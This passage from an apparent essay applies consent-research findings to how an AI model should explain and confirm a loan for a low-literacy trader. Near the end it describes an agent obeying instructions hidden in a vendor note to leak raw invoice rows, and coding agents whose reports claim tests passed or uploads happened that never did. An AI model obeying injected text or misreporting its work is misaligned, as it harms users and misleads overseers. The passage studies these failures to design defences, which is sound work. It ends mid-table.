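The medium form's success warrants caution. The researchers expected it to win and wrote it themselves, and no participant was deciding about real treatment. More importantly for the trader, they report that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants, although it did them no harm. Everyone also had to read the form on a screen, so we can infer little from the result about people who can barely read.

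### Speaking and showing

*A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) studied 311 adults who were eligible for a malaria treatment trial. Most people in the area were subsistence farmers, and more than three-quarters of the participants had no formal education.

One group received the usual explanation, in which trained field workers described the trial aloud in the participant's language from an English information sheet. This took 30 to 35 minutes. The other group watched a 19-minute video on a laptop. Members of the trial team acted out what would happen, animations illustrated side effects such as headaches, and a narrator explained everything in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof. Both groups then answered 26 questions that a computer played aloud in the same languages.

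The median score was 64% for the video and 40% for the usual procedure. The video group still scored higher 7, 14, 21 and 28 days later. Afolabi and colleagues extrapolated from the follow-up that the typical participant's score would halve after 67 days with the video and 41 days without it. Retention matters for a loan too, because the trader has to remember for 12 weeks what the lender may take.

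Both groups heard the explanation in their own language, so speech alone cannot account for the difference. Only the video showed people what would happen, and it gave everyone the same rehearsed account, whereas field workers varied in skill and experience. A voice assistant that only reads a contract aloud would have neither advantage.

In the focus groups, participants who had seen the video could often name side effects, while most of the others could not describe the risks at all. One man compared the dark urine that the drug can cause to *wonjo*, a dark red hibiscus drink. Most people in the usual-procedure group thought it morally wrong to leave the study early, whereas most of those who had watched the video knew that they could leave at any time. One of the video group said he had previously assumed that the doctors would be angry if he left. A trader who has asked her assistant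 to find a loan may likewise feel obliged to accept what it finds, so the assistant should tell her outright that she can refuse.

Participants still had a lot to learn after watching the video, and women in the trial did worse than men. Some participants found the video repetitive, and some preferred talking to a person because they could ask questions. An agent can offer both a prepared explanation and answers to questions, but the explanation should include the important facts so that the user doesn't have to ask for them.

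### What other trials found

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 39 randomized trials of 54 ways to improve consent. Where the data allowed, they pooled the results and expressed each rise in the average score in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Change | Number tested | Significantly improved understanding | Pooled effect |
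|---|---|---|---|
| Video or computer presentation | 16 | 31% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Rewritten form | 22 | 41% | 1.73 |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 33% | Not pooled |
| Other | 7 | 29% | Not pooled |

Rewritten forms appear to have by far the largest effect, but most trials of them asked people to imagine making a decision. The effect was 2.23 in these simulations and 0.57 in real settings, where it was not statistically significant. Emanuel and colleagues also ran a simulation, so their medium form might help real patients less than its score suggests.

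Longer discussions improved understanding most consistently, although only half of them produced a significant gain. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 0.53 and its results section gives 1.03. Nishimura and colleagues think nothing replaces a good conversation. In one small trial they describe, a computer character explained the form about as well as a person did. Both worked better than reading alone for patients with adequate health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. This is encouraging for conversational agents, but less so for users with low literacy, who need them most.

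The right kind of picture can help. In another trial in the review, parents read online about the risks and benefits of a study. They scored 67% when small pictures represented the numbers, against 49% with text and 45% with tables. The medium form in Emanuel and colleagues' trial also used tables, but it included so many other improvements that the tables may not have contributed to its success.

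The overall result for video is weak partly because of what researchers counted as multimedia, which in one case was the standard form on a computer screen. The effect of video also depends on the viewer. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a trial with 884 people in the comprehension analysis, 87.3% of those who only read the text got at least five of seven questions right, and adding a video made no difference. In the Gambia, the usual procedure produced a median score of 40%, which left much more room for improvement. The assistant should therefore switch to speech and pictures when the user struggles with text, but it has little reason to show a fluent reader a video.

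Remembering facts is also easier than seeing what follows from them. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* reports that people got about 90% of factual questions right, whether they watched a video or read a form. Only about 35% of each group correctly answered the one question that required an inference. The trader might remember that she must repay 12,400 without working out that the loan costs her 2,700, so the assistant should do that subtraction for her.

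### How well language models explain

Filming a video for every loan is impractical, so most agents will have a language model write the explanation. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from 2020 to 2025. Those studies mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date, so their error rates probably exaggerate how often current models go wrong. But the weaknesses in how the studies measured success still matter.

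Without instructions about the reader, the models wrote at too high a reading level. In a comparison of four chatbots, the best averaged a grade level of 10.6. In another study, asking ChatGPT to simplify its answers lowered the level from 12.2 to 7.5, and the quality remained high. Asking models to rewrite consent documents usually worked too, lowering the grade level by 10% to 47%. The exception was a set of pain medication leaflets that were already fairly easy to read. Their grade level rose from 8.3 to 10.2. An agent's developer should therefore specify a reading level and check the result.

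However, a grade level measures very little. The common Flesch-Kincaid formula is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose the assistant tells the trader, "You get 9,700. You pay back 12,400." If a faulty model swapped the two numbers, the sentences would have the same grade level but would describe a loan in which she repays less than she receives. Leaving out the fact that the lender can access her contacts would not raise the grade level either.

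Few researchers have tested whether explanations from language models improve patients' understanding. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography* (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries), Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) compared the usual consent conversation with one in which patients could ask GPT-3 questions. Dababneh and colleagues report that patients who used the model understood the risks significantly better and were about as satisfied as the others.

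In a trial reported in *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice* (Chung, Sidhom and colleagues, 2025), some patients talked to ChatGPT before seeing the doctor. Their consultations took 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the other patients, and the staff who treated them rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7. That rating is an impression, which is much weaker evidence than a test. In a Chinese trial, patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied with the information they received.

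Lower anxiety is good for someone who has already decided on a suitable operation, but some worry may be appropriate for someone considering an expensive loan. The model-written pain-medication leaflets were more positive in tone than the traditional ones, and a similarly positive description of Lender A's offer could make the trader less careful. Satisfaction is also a poor measure because it can depend on who people think is speaking. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment in which 59.5% of participants were satisfied with a consent conversation attributed to AI, while more than 93% were satisfied with the same conversation when it was attributed to a junior doctor or a surgeon.

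Ratings by experts can mislead too. *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's opening summaries of four consent forms with summaries written by people. Eight of the paper's authors scored both sets. The model's summaries got 90.6% for understandability and the human ones 67.2%. For "actionability" the scores were 100% and 0%, but this measure was a single yes-or-no item, whether the summary explained how to give consent. The item is sensible, because knowing how to give or refuse consent is part of the minimum understanding that Millum and Bromwich require. But the human-written forms may have given this information after the summary.

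### What simplification can remove

*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite liver surgery consent forms from seven South Korean hospitals for a seventh grader while keeping all essential information. The forms became about a quarter shorter, and the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%.

Liver surgeons then rated the old and new forms without knowing which was which. Their average score for the description of risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92 on a three-point scale. The drop was statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for differences between hospitals and raters, but just short of significance in a simpler comparison.

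The model had generally kept the list of possible complications but often removed the explanation of how serious they were, what they could lead to and how doctors would treat them. For example, the new forms still mentioned liver failure but gave less idea of when it was likely, and a patient can't weigh a risk from its name alone. However, the surgeons may also have marked the forms down for sounding unprofessional, and Oh and colleagues did not test any patients, who might have understood the shorter version better.

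The same problem could occur when a model explains a loan. "The lender will access your contacts" preserves the item on the list but leaves out that the lender can copy the numbers of the trader's family and customers. If the contract lets the lender call them when she pays late, she needs to hear that too. The instruction to keep all essential information did not prevent the problem in Korea, so a developer should give the model a specific list of facts to preserve.

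Koliou and colleagues suggest similar instructions for surgical leaflets. The model should use only an approved text, keep every number and time period, and say when information is missing. They stress that nobody has validated these instructions and that a clinician must still check the result. Models can also add information that isn't in the source. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a test in which GPT-4 made errors this way when it summarized consent forms for cancer trials. If Lender A's contract doesn't explain what happens after a missed payment, the assistant should tell the trader so, and not fill the gap with what lenders usually do.

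### Translation and speech

If the trader needs the contract translated, an error can undo all this work, even when the translator is a professional. In *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* (2014), Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues describe how they made the Gambian video. Three language professionals translated the information sheet aloud, and three other native speakers confirmed that the recordings matched the English. Four reviewers then found that one narrator had said "lower abdominal pain" where the original had "abdominal pain", and that nausea was missing from the list of side effects. One reviewer also noticed that the video did not mention dark urine, a sign of a serious complication.

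All four reviewers thought the narrators' dialects were widely understandable. But when the researchers tested the video on 42 people, about 10% asked for changes to the Fula version because it used the wrong dialect. About 90% of the group were Mandinka, so the people who asked for changes may have been most of those the Fula version was meant for.

The Gambian languages in the trial have no standard written form, so translators cannot use one of their usual checks, which is to have someone else translate the written text back and compare the result with the original. Instead, a bilingual person has to listen to the recording. Developers also have less text and recorded speech to train and test models in such languages, so machine translation and speech recognition are likely to be weakest for the users who depend on them most.

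The studies of AI and consent provide little reassurance about translation. Of those Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, one found that 92% of ChatGPT's answers were adequate in both English and Chinese, while another found that the quality of chatbots' answers differed between English and Spanish. Neither measured how often a model mistranslates a term that someone is about to accept. Koliou and colleagues recommend that a clinician verify all the important information in a machine translation, and still consider professional interpreters necessary in some cases.

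An agent cannot wait for an interpreter before every loan. But loans have similar terms, so a developer could prepare a few dozen sentences in each language, such as "You pay back this much" and "The lender can copy your contacts", and have native speakers check the recordings in advance. The software would then insert the amounts and dates from the transaction. This would sound less natural than free conversation, but the sentences would be checked. If the trader asks something that they do not cover, the agent can answer freely and tell her that nobody has checked this translation. If the agent cannot explain a term reliably in her language, it should not ask her to accept that term until someone who can explain it joins the conversation.

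A voice assistant also has to understand the user's reply. Market noise or an unfamiliar accent could cause it to mistake a question for a yes. For a loan, asking the user to name the lender or press a large, clearly marked button would be safer than accepting a single word.

### Explaining the loan to the trader

The assistant should begin with what it is asking and the fact that it has not acted yet. Money comes next, because the amounts are the main thing the trader is agreeing to. The lender's powers over her account and phone follow, and then the alternative. She also needs to hear about the commission, and how to accept or refuse. In speech, the whole explanation might be:

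> "This is a loan, and I have not taken it yet. You get 9,700. You pay back 12,400 over 12 weeks, so the loan costs you 2,700. The lender takes the payments out of your account itself. It can also copy all the names and numbers in your phone, and you cannot undo that. Another lender gives you 10,000, but you wait two days. You pay back 11,000, so that loan costs you 1,000. That lender does not use your contacts. The company that makes me earns money if you take the first loan. If you want a loan, you can tell me which one. You can also say no to both."

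This takes about a minute to say. The assistant should pause after each part and repeat it if she asks, because a listener cannot reread an earlier sentence.

The assistant should describe the loan in amounts of money rather than percentages. Lender A could truthfully describe its loan as 10,000 for 12 weeks at 24%, with a fee of 300. To learn what that costs, the trader would have to subtract the fee from the loan, calculate the interest, add it to the 10,000, and compare the two results. If the assistant instead says "You get 9,700" and "You pay back 12,400", she only has to compare two figures, which anyone who handles money can do. The assistant should also tell her when each payment is due and how large it is, since she may be able to afford the total but not the individual installments.

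The assistant has to use the same measures for both loans, because giving the total cost of one and the weekly payment of the other would be misleading even if both numbers were correct. On the screen, it could show ten coins going to the trader and the coins she pays back, nearly thirteen for Lender A and eleven for Lender B. The trial with parents suggests that small pictures like these would work better than a table, although it tested medical risks, not prices.

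The assistant can leave out the lender's company history, repeated assurances and most of the legal boilerplate, as long as the trader can ask for them. It must not leave out any fact that could reasonably change her answer. For this loan, those facts include the total repayment, the due dates, the automatic debit, the use of her contacts, the consequences of paying late, the cheaper alternative and the commission. If the assistant can't explain these in a minute, it should take longer or divide the decision into parts. For instance, it could ask about the contacts separately if she can refuse their use and still get the loan.

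The user should be able to choose speech or text, and to switch between them later. Speech suits someone who reads little, but if her phone reads out the size of her debt at her market stall, her customers may hear it. The assistant could offer to wait until she is alone, or show the amounts in large numerals and play the rest through an earpiece.

A person can misunderstand even a good explanation. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* found that chatbots explaining cancer operations almost never checked whether the reader had understood. The assistant should ask the trader to explain the loan in her own words, a method called teach-back, before it treats her answer as permission.

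## Testing whether the user has understood

Suppose the trader hears about both loans and picks Lender A because she wants the money today. She may have weighed the extra 1,700 against the two-day wait, or she may have missed that the lender will copy her contacts. The assistant can't tell which from her choice alone, so it needs another way to find out. Simply asking her whether she understood works badly.

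### Asking people whether they understood

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and then asked eight multiple-choice questions about it. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to who had misunderstood. The correlation between a person's rating and score was only 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The averages don't show this mismatch, because the average rating (4.22 out of 5) and the average score (6.81 out of 8) were both about 85% of the maximum.

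Participants who would sign, those who would refuse and those who said it depended all had similar scores, so willingness to sign did not indicate understanding. Most participants had degrees and lived in cities, so people like the trader would probably score lower.

People overestimate their understanding even more when they skim. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning website. The parents saw its privacy policy in one of six formats and then answered six questions. They agreed 85% of the time that they had read and understood the whole policy. Yet depending on the format, only 15% to 42% of them passed by getting at least five answers right. The median parent shown plain text spent ten seconds on the policy.

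In the three groups that could consent whatever their score, 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed, so understanding the policy made no visible difference to whether they consented. The website was part of an experiment, and parents might take more care with a real one. Still, the readers in Emanuel and colleagues' trial were also imagining a decision, and they did much better on a subject that sounded more serious. Even so, about 95% of them felt well informed, while their average score was 71%.

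*An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* recommends asking people how clear something was to find passages that need rewriting. The assistant can ask "Was any of that unclear?" and explain more if the trader says yes, but it learns very little if she says no.

### How teach-back works

In teach-back, a wrong answer leads to a correction and another question. Lum, Farro and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, set out a version for a trial with people aged 70 or over:

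1. A staff member reads the consent form aloud, word for word. The form is in large print and below a sixth-grade reading level.
2. The person has time to ask questions.
3. The staff member asks four questions about the study.
4. If an answer is wrong, the staff member explains that point again and repeats the check.
5. Once the person has answered everything correctly, the staff member asks for consent.

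Anyone who needs more than three attempts cannot join the trial. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* (Sudore, Le and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar protocol that excludes people after three failed attempts. It applies the same limit to the relatives or friends patients chose to make medical decisions for them, so nobody assumes that they understand.

Two studies show how many attempts people need to understand a consent form. *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (Sudore et al., 2006) reports on 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. *"Teach-to-Goal" to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore et al., 2017) reports on 129 older people in jail. In both, staff read a simple form aloud and repeated the explanation and the questions until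 people got everything right or could not continue.

| | Sudore and colleagues, 2006 | Ahalt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 7 | 9 |
| Passed on the first attempt | 28% | 46% |
| Passed on the second attempt | 52% | 44% |
| Passed later | 18% | 7% |
| Never passed | 2% | 3% |

Everyone in the jail study was otherwise ready to sign. Without the test, more than half would have signed while mistaken about at least one point, even though a trained person had just read them a text written at a fifth-grade level, with no time limit. In the 2006 study, people with lower literacy needed more attempts, but nearly all eventually passed.

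The final pass rates may overstate what people learned. The seven questions in the 2006 study were true-or-false, according to Sudore in the Institute of Medicine's workshop summary *Informed Consent and Health Literacy* (2015). Anyone told that a true-or-false answer is wrong knows the right one, so some participants may have learned what to say without understanding the fact behind it. Neither study had a comparison group that went without the repetition. Randomized trials have had mixed results. Nishimura and colleagues found a significant gain in only one of three trials of quizzes with feedback. However, Sudore cites a study of surgical patients in which comprehension rose from 53% to 70% when patients repeated the information back.

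Explaining what users got wrong seems to matter more than letting them try again. In three of Ma and colleagues' groups, parents who failed the quiz had to retake it before they could consent. The software told them which questions they had missed, but not the right answers, and sent them back to the same policy. Only 29 of 113 (26%) passed the second time, compared with about 72% in the 2006 study. The parents' questions were probably harder, and nobody was sitting with them, but they also got no new explanation of what they had missed. Even in the group that improved most, about a fifth of the answers that were right the first time were wrong the second, so some of the original right answers may have been guesses.

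A language model can easily supply the missing explanation, because it can reword a point as often as the user needs. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, a systematic review, suggests that this may be most of what is needed. It reports that simple correction and repetition can improve comprehension, and questions whether a full multimedia presentation is worth the extra resources.

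### Why a spoken explanation still needs a test

The trader's difficulty with reading may still matter even though she uses a voice assistant. In *Health literacy predicts participant understanding of orally-presented informed consent information*, Ownby, Acevedo and colleagues (2015) showed 334 people a 50-second video, in English or Spanish, of a researcher explaining a drug trial. Participants then answered an average of 3.7 out of six questions correctly.

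Demographic differences and general cognitive ability together accounted for 17% of the variation in scores. Adding measures of health literacy raised this to 29%, and the differences by language and race were no longer significant. The questions appeared on a screen, so reading may have affected the scores. But the result makes sense even for pure speech, because someone who has rarely dealt with side effects or interest has to learn what they are while the speaker moves on.

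Probability caused the most trouble. Only 17% of the English speakers and 10% of the Spanish speakers could say how likely the severe muscle side effect was, which meant matching the word "rare" to one of several probabilities. If an assistant says late fees are "rare", the trader also has to work out what probability that means, so the assistant should give a count if it has one, such as "5 of every 100 borrowers".

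### What AI systems do now

AI systems seldom test anyone's understanding. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* collected 24 answers from four chatbots in July 2025. Only one answer included an attempt to gauge understanding, an offer to help with the meaning of a pathology result, and none asked the patient to explain anything back. The researchers sent each chatbot a single message asking for information, so a longer conversation might have gone better, and newer models may behave differently. But an agent whose user says "yes, go ahead" also has little reason to start asking questions unless its developer has told it to.

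Developers have mostly tested how well the system answers questions, which doesn't show whether the user could answer them well. RESPECT, a consent assistant built at Stanford, uses approved documents to answer questions about a study. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) tested it on 100 questions it should refuse, such as misleading or ethically inappropriate ones, and 36 it should answer. It refused 97% of the first set and answered 69% of the second. GPT-4, working directly from the consent form, refused 90% and answered all 36.

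Five members of the research team rated RESPECT's answers, mostly above 4 out of 5. One evaluator noticed that it avoided stating exact payments to participants even when asked, which would make a loan assistant useless. No prospective participants took part, so the evaluation can't show whether RESPECT helps anyone understand a study. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which language models did well on medical tasks by themselves but did not improve the decisions of the people who used them.

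Language models can write comprehension questions fairly well. For *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions about cancer trials from the trials' consent forms. Waters (2025) reports in *AI meets informed consent*, an editorial about the study, that GPT-4's questions and answers agreed closely with human annotators' responses.

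A question that anyone could answer without reading the form would produce perfect agreement with the answer key, so agreement does not make a question a good test. The same study also relied partly on self-report. In more than 80% of survey responses, people reported that a GPT-4 summary had improved their understanding of one trial. Waters notes that ethics boards review consent materials even when people write them. A developer could likewise have people check a small stock of loan questions in advance, as with the prepared translations.

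### How easily a guesser can pass

Suppose the assistant asks the trader three questions with three options each, and she guesses every answer. Her chance of passing is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or one in 27. That is low enough for most purposes, but it rises if she can try again:

| Chance that a guesser has passed | After one attempt | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions each time | 3.7% | 7.3% | 10.7% |
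| Same questions, and she learns which answers were wrong | 3.7% | 29.6% | 100% |

The first row is 1 − (26/27)^n for *n* attempts. In the second row, she keeps her right answers and never repeats a wrong one. After two attempts, she has tried up to two of the three options for each question, so her chance of having passed is (2/3)³, or 8 in 27. By the third attempt, only the right options are left, so with this kind of feedback anyone who keeps track of her answers will pass.

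Few people guess every answer. More often, they understand part of what they are authorizing and guess the rest, which makes them more likely to pass by luck. If the trader understands the money but not the contacts, she has to guess only one answer and passes one time in three. Suppose 60 of 100 users understand what happens to their contacts and the other 40 guess. About 13 of the 40 will pass, so about 18% of the 73 people who pass will not understand what happens to their contacts. Under the rules in the second row, all 40 will have passed by the third attempt.

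A pass mark below 100% causes a similar problem. In Ma and colleagues' quiz, only 32% of parents answered the hardest question correctly the first time, but a parent could pass with five out of six without ever getting it right. Users should have to answer every question correctly if the facts are important enough to test.

The wording of the options can also give the answer away. WGU Labs' *Test taking savvy isn't knowledge* describes a team that suspected its AI question generator was writing options like this. A developer can check by showing people the options without the question. If they still choose the right one much more than a third of the time, the options need rewriting.

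### Why open questions are better

An open question gives the user nothing to choose from, so guessing rarely works. It can also reveal a mistake the developer did not foresee. Sudore once asked a patient what ticking "limited additional interventions" meant on a form about life-sustaining treatment. The patient answered, "I only want to be on machines for a few days." The form's definition excluded a breathing tube altogether, so a doctor following it would not have done what the patient wanted. A multiple-choice question would have revealed this only if its writer had thought to include that misreading.

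Someone who repeats "I pay back 12,400" ten seconds after hearing it may only have memorized it. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* found that people who remember the facts often can't say what follows from them. At least one question should therefore describe a situation the user could face and ask what would happen.

### When the agent marks its own test

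The easiest way to judge an open answer is to have the agent that explained the loan do it. One risk is that if the agent has misread the repayment in the contract as 11,400, the same error will be in its explanation, its question and the answer it checks against. It will then wrongly correct a trader who has the right figure from the lender's leaflet.

The agent also has a reason to be lenient, because it can finish the task only if the trader passes, and in this case its maker earns a commission too. It might accept "yes, the phone thing" as an answer about her contacts, or ask "So you know the lender can copy your contacts, right?", which, like "Do you understand?", she can answer with just a yes. But a strict agent could fail her for a correct answer if its speech recognition is poor in her language.

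Most of these problems can be fixed in practice. The surrounding software should take the correct answers from the lender's terms and record them before the trader speaks. It can check amounts of money itself. A second model can judge her other answers, given only the question, the correct answer and her words, and not which lender pays a commission. If that model can't tell whether an answer is right, the assistant should ask again in a different way rather than count it as a pass.

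A second model from the same company is still under that company's control, so someone outside the company should check the results. The check is simple in principle. The outside checker collects real answers from users, including many who have misunderstood, has people grade them, and counts how often the model passes someone it should have failed. None of the studies of AI systems described here measured this error. Until developers measure it, a pass from a model is weaker evidence than a pass from one of Sudore's staff.

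### Three questions for the trader

Sudore criticizes ordinary teach-back for starting with facts when it should start with what the person cares about. The assistant could begin by asking the trader what she needs the money for and when. If she has to pay a supplier tonight, the two-day wait matters a great deal, and the assistant can explain both loans with that in mind. After she has chosen Lender A, it could ask:

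| Question | A correct answer includes | A mistake to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| "Your sister asks what this loan will cost you. What do you tell her?" | She gets 9,700 and pays back 12,400, or it costs her 2,700 | "It costs 300", which counts only the fee |
| "After you say yes, what can the lender do with your account and your phone?" | It takes the payments itself and can copy her contacts, which she cannot undo | "It only calls me" |
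| "If you did not take this loan, what else could you do?" | Take the cheaper loan and wait two days, or take neither | "Nothing, this is the only one" |

The assistant should ask one question at a time and wait for the answer. If the trader mentions her account but not her phone, it can ask "And your phone?" without suggesting the answer. If she is wrong, it should explain that point in new words and then ask a new question that she can't answer by repeating the correction, such as "One of your customers gets a call from the lender. How could the lender have the number?"

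Answering may also change her mind. After telling an imaginary sister that she will pay 2,700 to borrow 9,700 for 12 weeks, she may want to hear about Lender B again, and the assistant should let her go back without fuss.

Three attempts per point is a sensible limit, in line with the medical protocols. If the user fails the third, the assistant should not treat her yes as permission, and it needs another route, such as bringing in a person she trusts. Being excluded from a study does people fairly little harm, but a trader who fails a test may lose a loan she needs.

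### Whether testing is demeaning or slow

Adults may resent being quizzed, especially by a machine that is supposed to work for them. The trader runs a business and may handle more money in a week than the person who designed the test. The assistant can partly address this by saying, "I want to check that I explained this properly," which is true, since a wrong answer is often the explainer's fault. It should also question everyone who takes out such a loan, so that nobody is singled out for her accent or schooling.

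Testing users without teaching them would be unfair. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 12% of parents with a high-school education passed the first time, compared with 32% of those with graduate degrees. If people had only one attempt, the test would mainly exclude those it is meant to protect. On the second attempt, the less educated parents passed more often than those with bachelor's or graduate degrees. Ahalt and colleagues argue that people in jail have a right to take part in research, and that testing lets them do so knowing what they have joined.

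Testing takes time and patience. In the study of surgical patients, having patients repeat the information back added 2.6 minutes. In the most demanding of Ma and colleagues' groups, about 44% of parents called the process a burden, compared with 17% of those who saw plain text. Those parents were reading about a children's website. People might accept more effort before taking on a debt of 12,400, but not before buying a bus ticket.

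The earlier formula for the value of a prompt can show when a test is worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that one action in fifty is wrong, and that a test raises the user's chance of catching it from 13.6% to 45%. The size of that improvement is an assumption. The test is then worth 0.314 × 0.02 × L, where L is the possible loss, or about 0.6 when L is 100, 3 when it is 500 and 31 when it is 5,000. Two or three minutes of a trader's time might be worth about 3, so the assistant should save its questions for large losses and for things she can't take back, such as her contacts. If tests were frequent, users would also get used to them and soon learn to recite the answers.

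A user who doesn't want to be questioned can reasonably skip some of the questions, just as Sreenivasan's dying patient can decline to hear the risk figures. But the assistant should at least ask her what she will owe and what the lender may take, because if she can't answer, she doesn't yet understand what she would be authorizing.

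## Showing exactly what will be carried out

The trader can answer every question about a loan correctly and still authorize something else. Her answers show that she understood the explanation, but the assistant may have described the action wrongly, or an earlier step may have changed what the action does. Testing her understanding cannot reveal either problem, so the approval prompt also has to show what the software is about to do and what will happen as a result.

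### When a harmless request completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Partway through, the agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to hold back.

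Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. A reviewer can spot a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, in the request itself, but has to connect the request with earlier steps to spot a cumulative one.

The trader could run into the same problem without any hidden instructions. Suppose she tells the assistant, "Don't give anyone my contacts," and picks Lender B. The assistant reuses the application file it prepared for Lender A, which includes her contact list, and asks, "Send your application to Lender B?" She wants to apply, so she says yes.

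Technical detail alone would not help a user who cannot check it. Of the 290 user reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py shows the exact command, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

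The agent could summarize its earlier steps for the user, but such summaries leave out a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims about them.

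Any useful summary leaves out most actions, so the low percentage isn't a fault in itself. But a reader can't tell whether the missing actions mattered. The reports left out about as much whether or not a developer later had to correct the agent's work.

Some reports also made claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another said it had uploaded its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no upload. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. So when an agent does something other than what the user approved, its report may still describe the approved plan.

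Using a second model to compare the report with the log is not reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of the harder claims by hand and found that 36% were supported, while their model had labeled 67% as supported. This evidence comes only from programming, but it suggests that when the trader's assistant tells her it has removed her contacts from the application, the software should check the file.

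### Four principles for the approval screen

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles. They apply to the trader's loan as well as to the invoices:

| Principle | Invoices | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's instruction | "Summary totals only" | "Don't give anyone my contacts" |
| Show the exact action | Send report.csv to the auditor | Send this file to Lender B |
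| State the combined consequence | The auditor would get a file made from raw invoice rows | Lender B would get the names and numbers in her phone |
| Make each claim checkable | Links to the recorded steps that produced the file | The step that added the contacts, and the contacts themselves |

The screen shows the instruction in the user's exact words, so she doesn't have to rely on memory or on the agent's paraphrase. This works only if she has given a relevant instruction. Someone who said "get me a loan" has set no limit for the screen to show, which is another reason to encourage narrow standing rules.

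The details of the action come from a record of what the agent is trying to do. The software also has to check them again if anything changes after the user approves. If the trader agrees to repay Lender B 11,000 and the amount in the application then changes to 11,400, her approval no longer covers the repayment.

The ledger shows the combined consequence directly above the decision buttons. It does not label the action a violation, partly because the researchers wanted the interfaces they compared to contain the same facts. That reason does not apply to a real product, which could add, "You told me not to do this."

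### Where the consequence statement comes from

To know what report.csv contains, the software has to track where its contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this by giving each new file the origins of everything the agent used to write it:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input *k*)

The new file's origins include all the origins of its inputs. This can overstate what the file contains, because the agent may have copied only a little of each input, but it stops the software from losing track of sensitive data. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete.

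In a test with 120 violating actions, the monitor caught 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. The researchers also let it block actions by two small language models. Across 120 malicious runs with each, the number with unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

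The monitor caught 86% of cumulative violations, but only 64% when part of the record was missing. With those gaps, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Records on a phone are likely to have similar gaps, because the assistant, the lender's website and the payment app may each keep their own.

A language model could look for consequential decisions in the available records, but it would miss many. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The models had to identify the decision and its evidence from the earlier part of the session. Organizing the evidence for them usually helped, but none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure. An accurate consequence statement can therefore still omit the most important fact.

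### What 80 reviewers decided

Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 per interface. Each person approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, documents or purchases. Half the requests violated the user's instructions.

The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of violating requests that reviewers approved. The researchers also reported the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless, wanted requests that reviewers approved.

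| | Short description | Exact action | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
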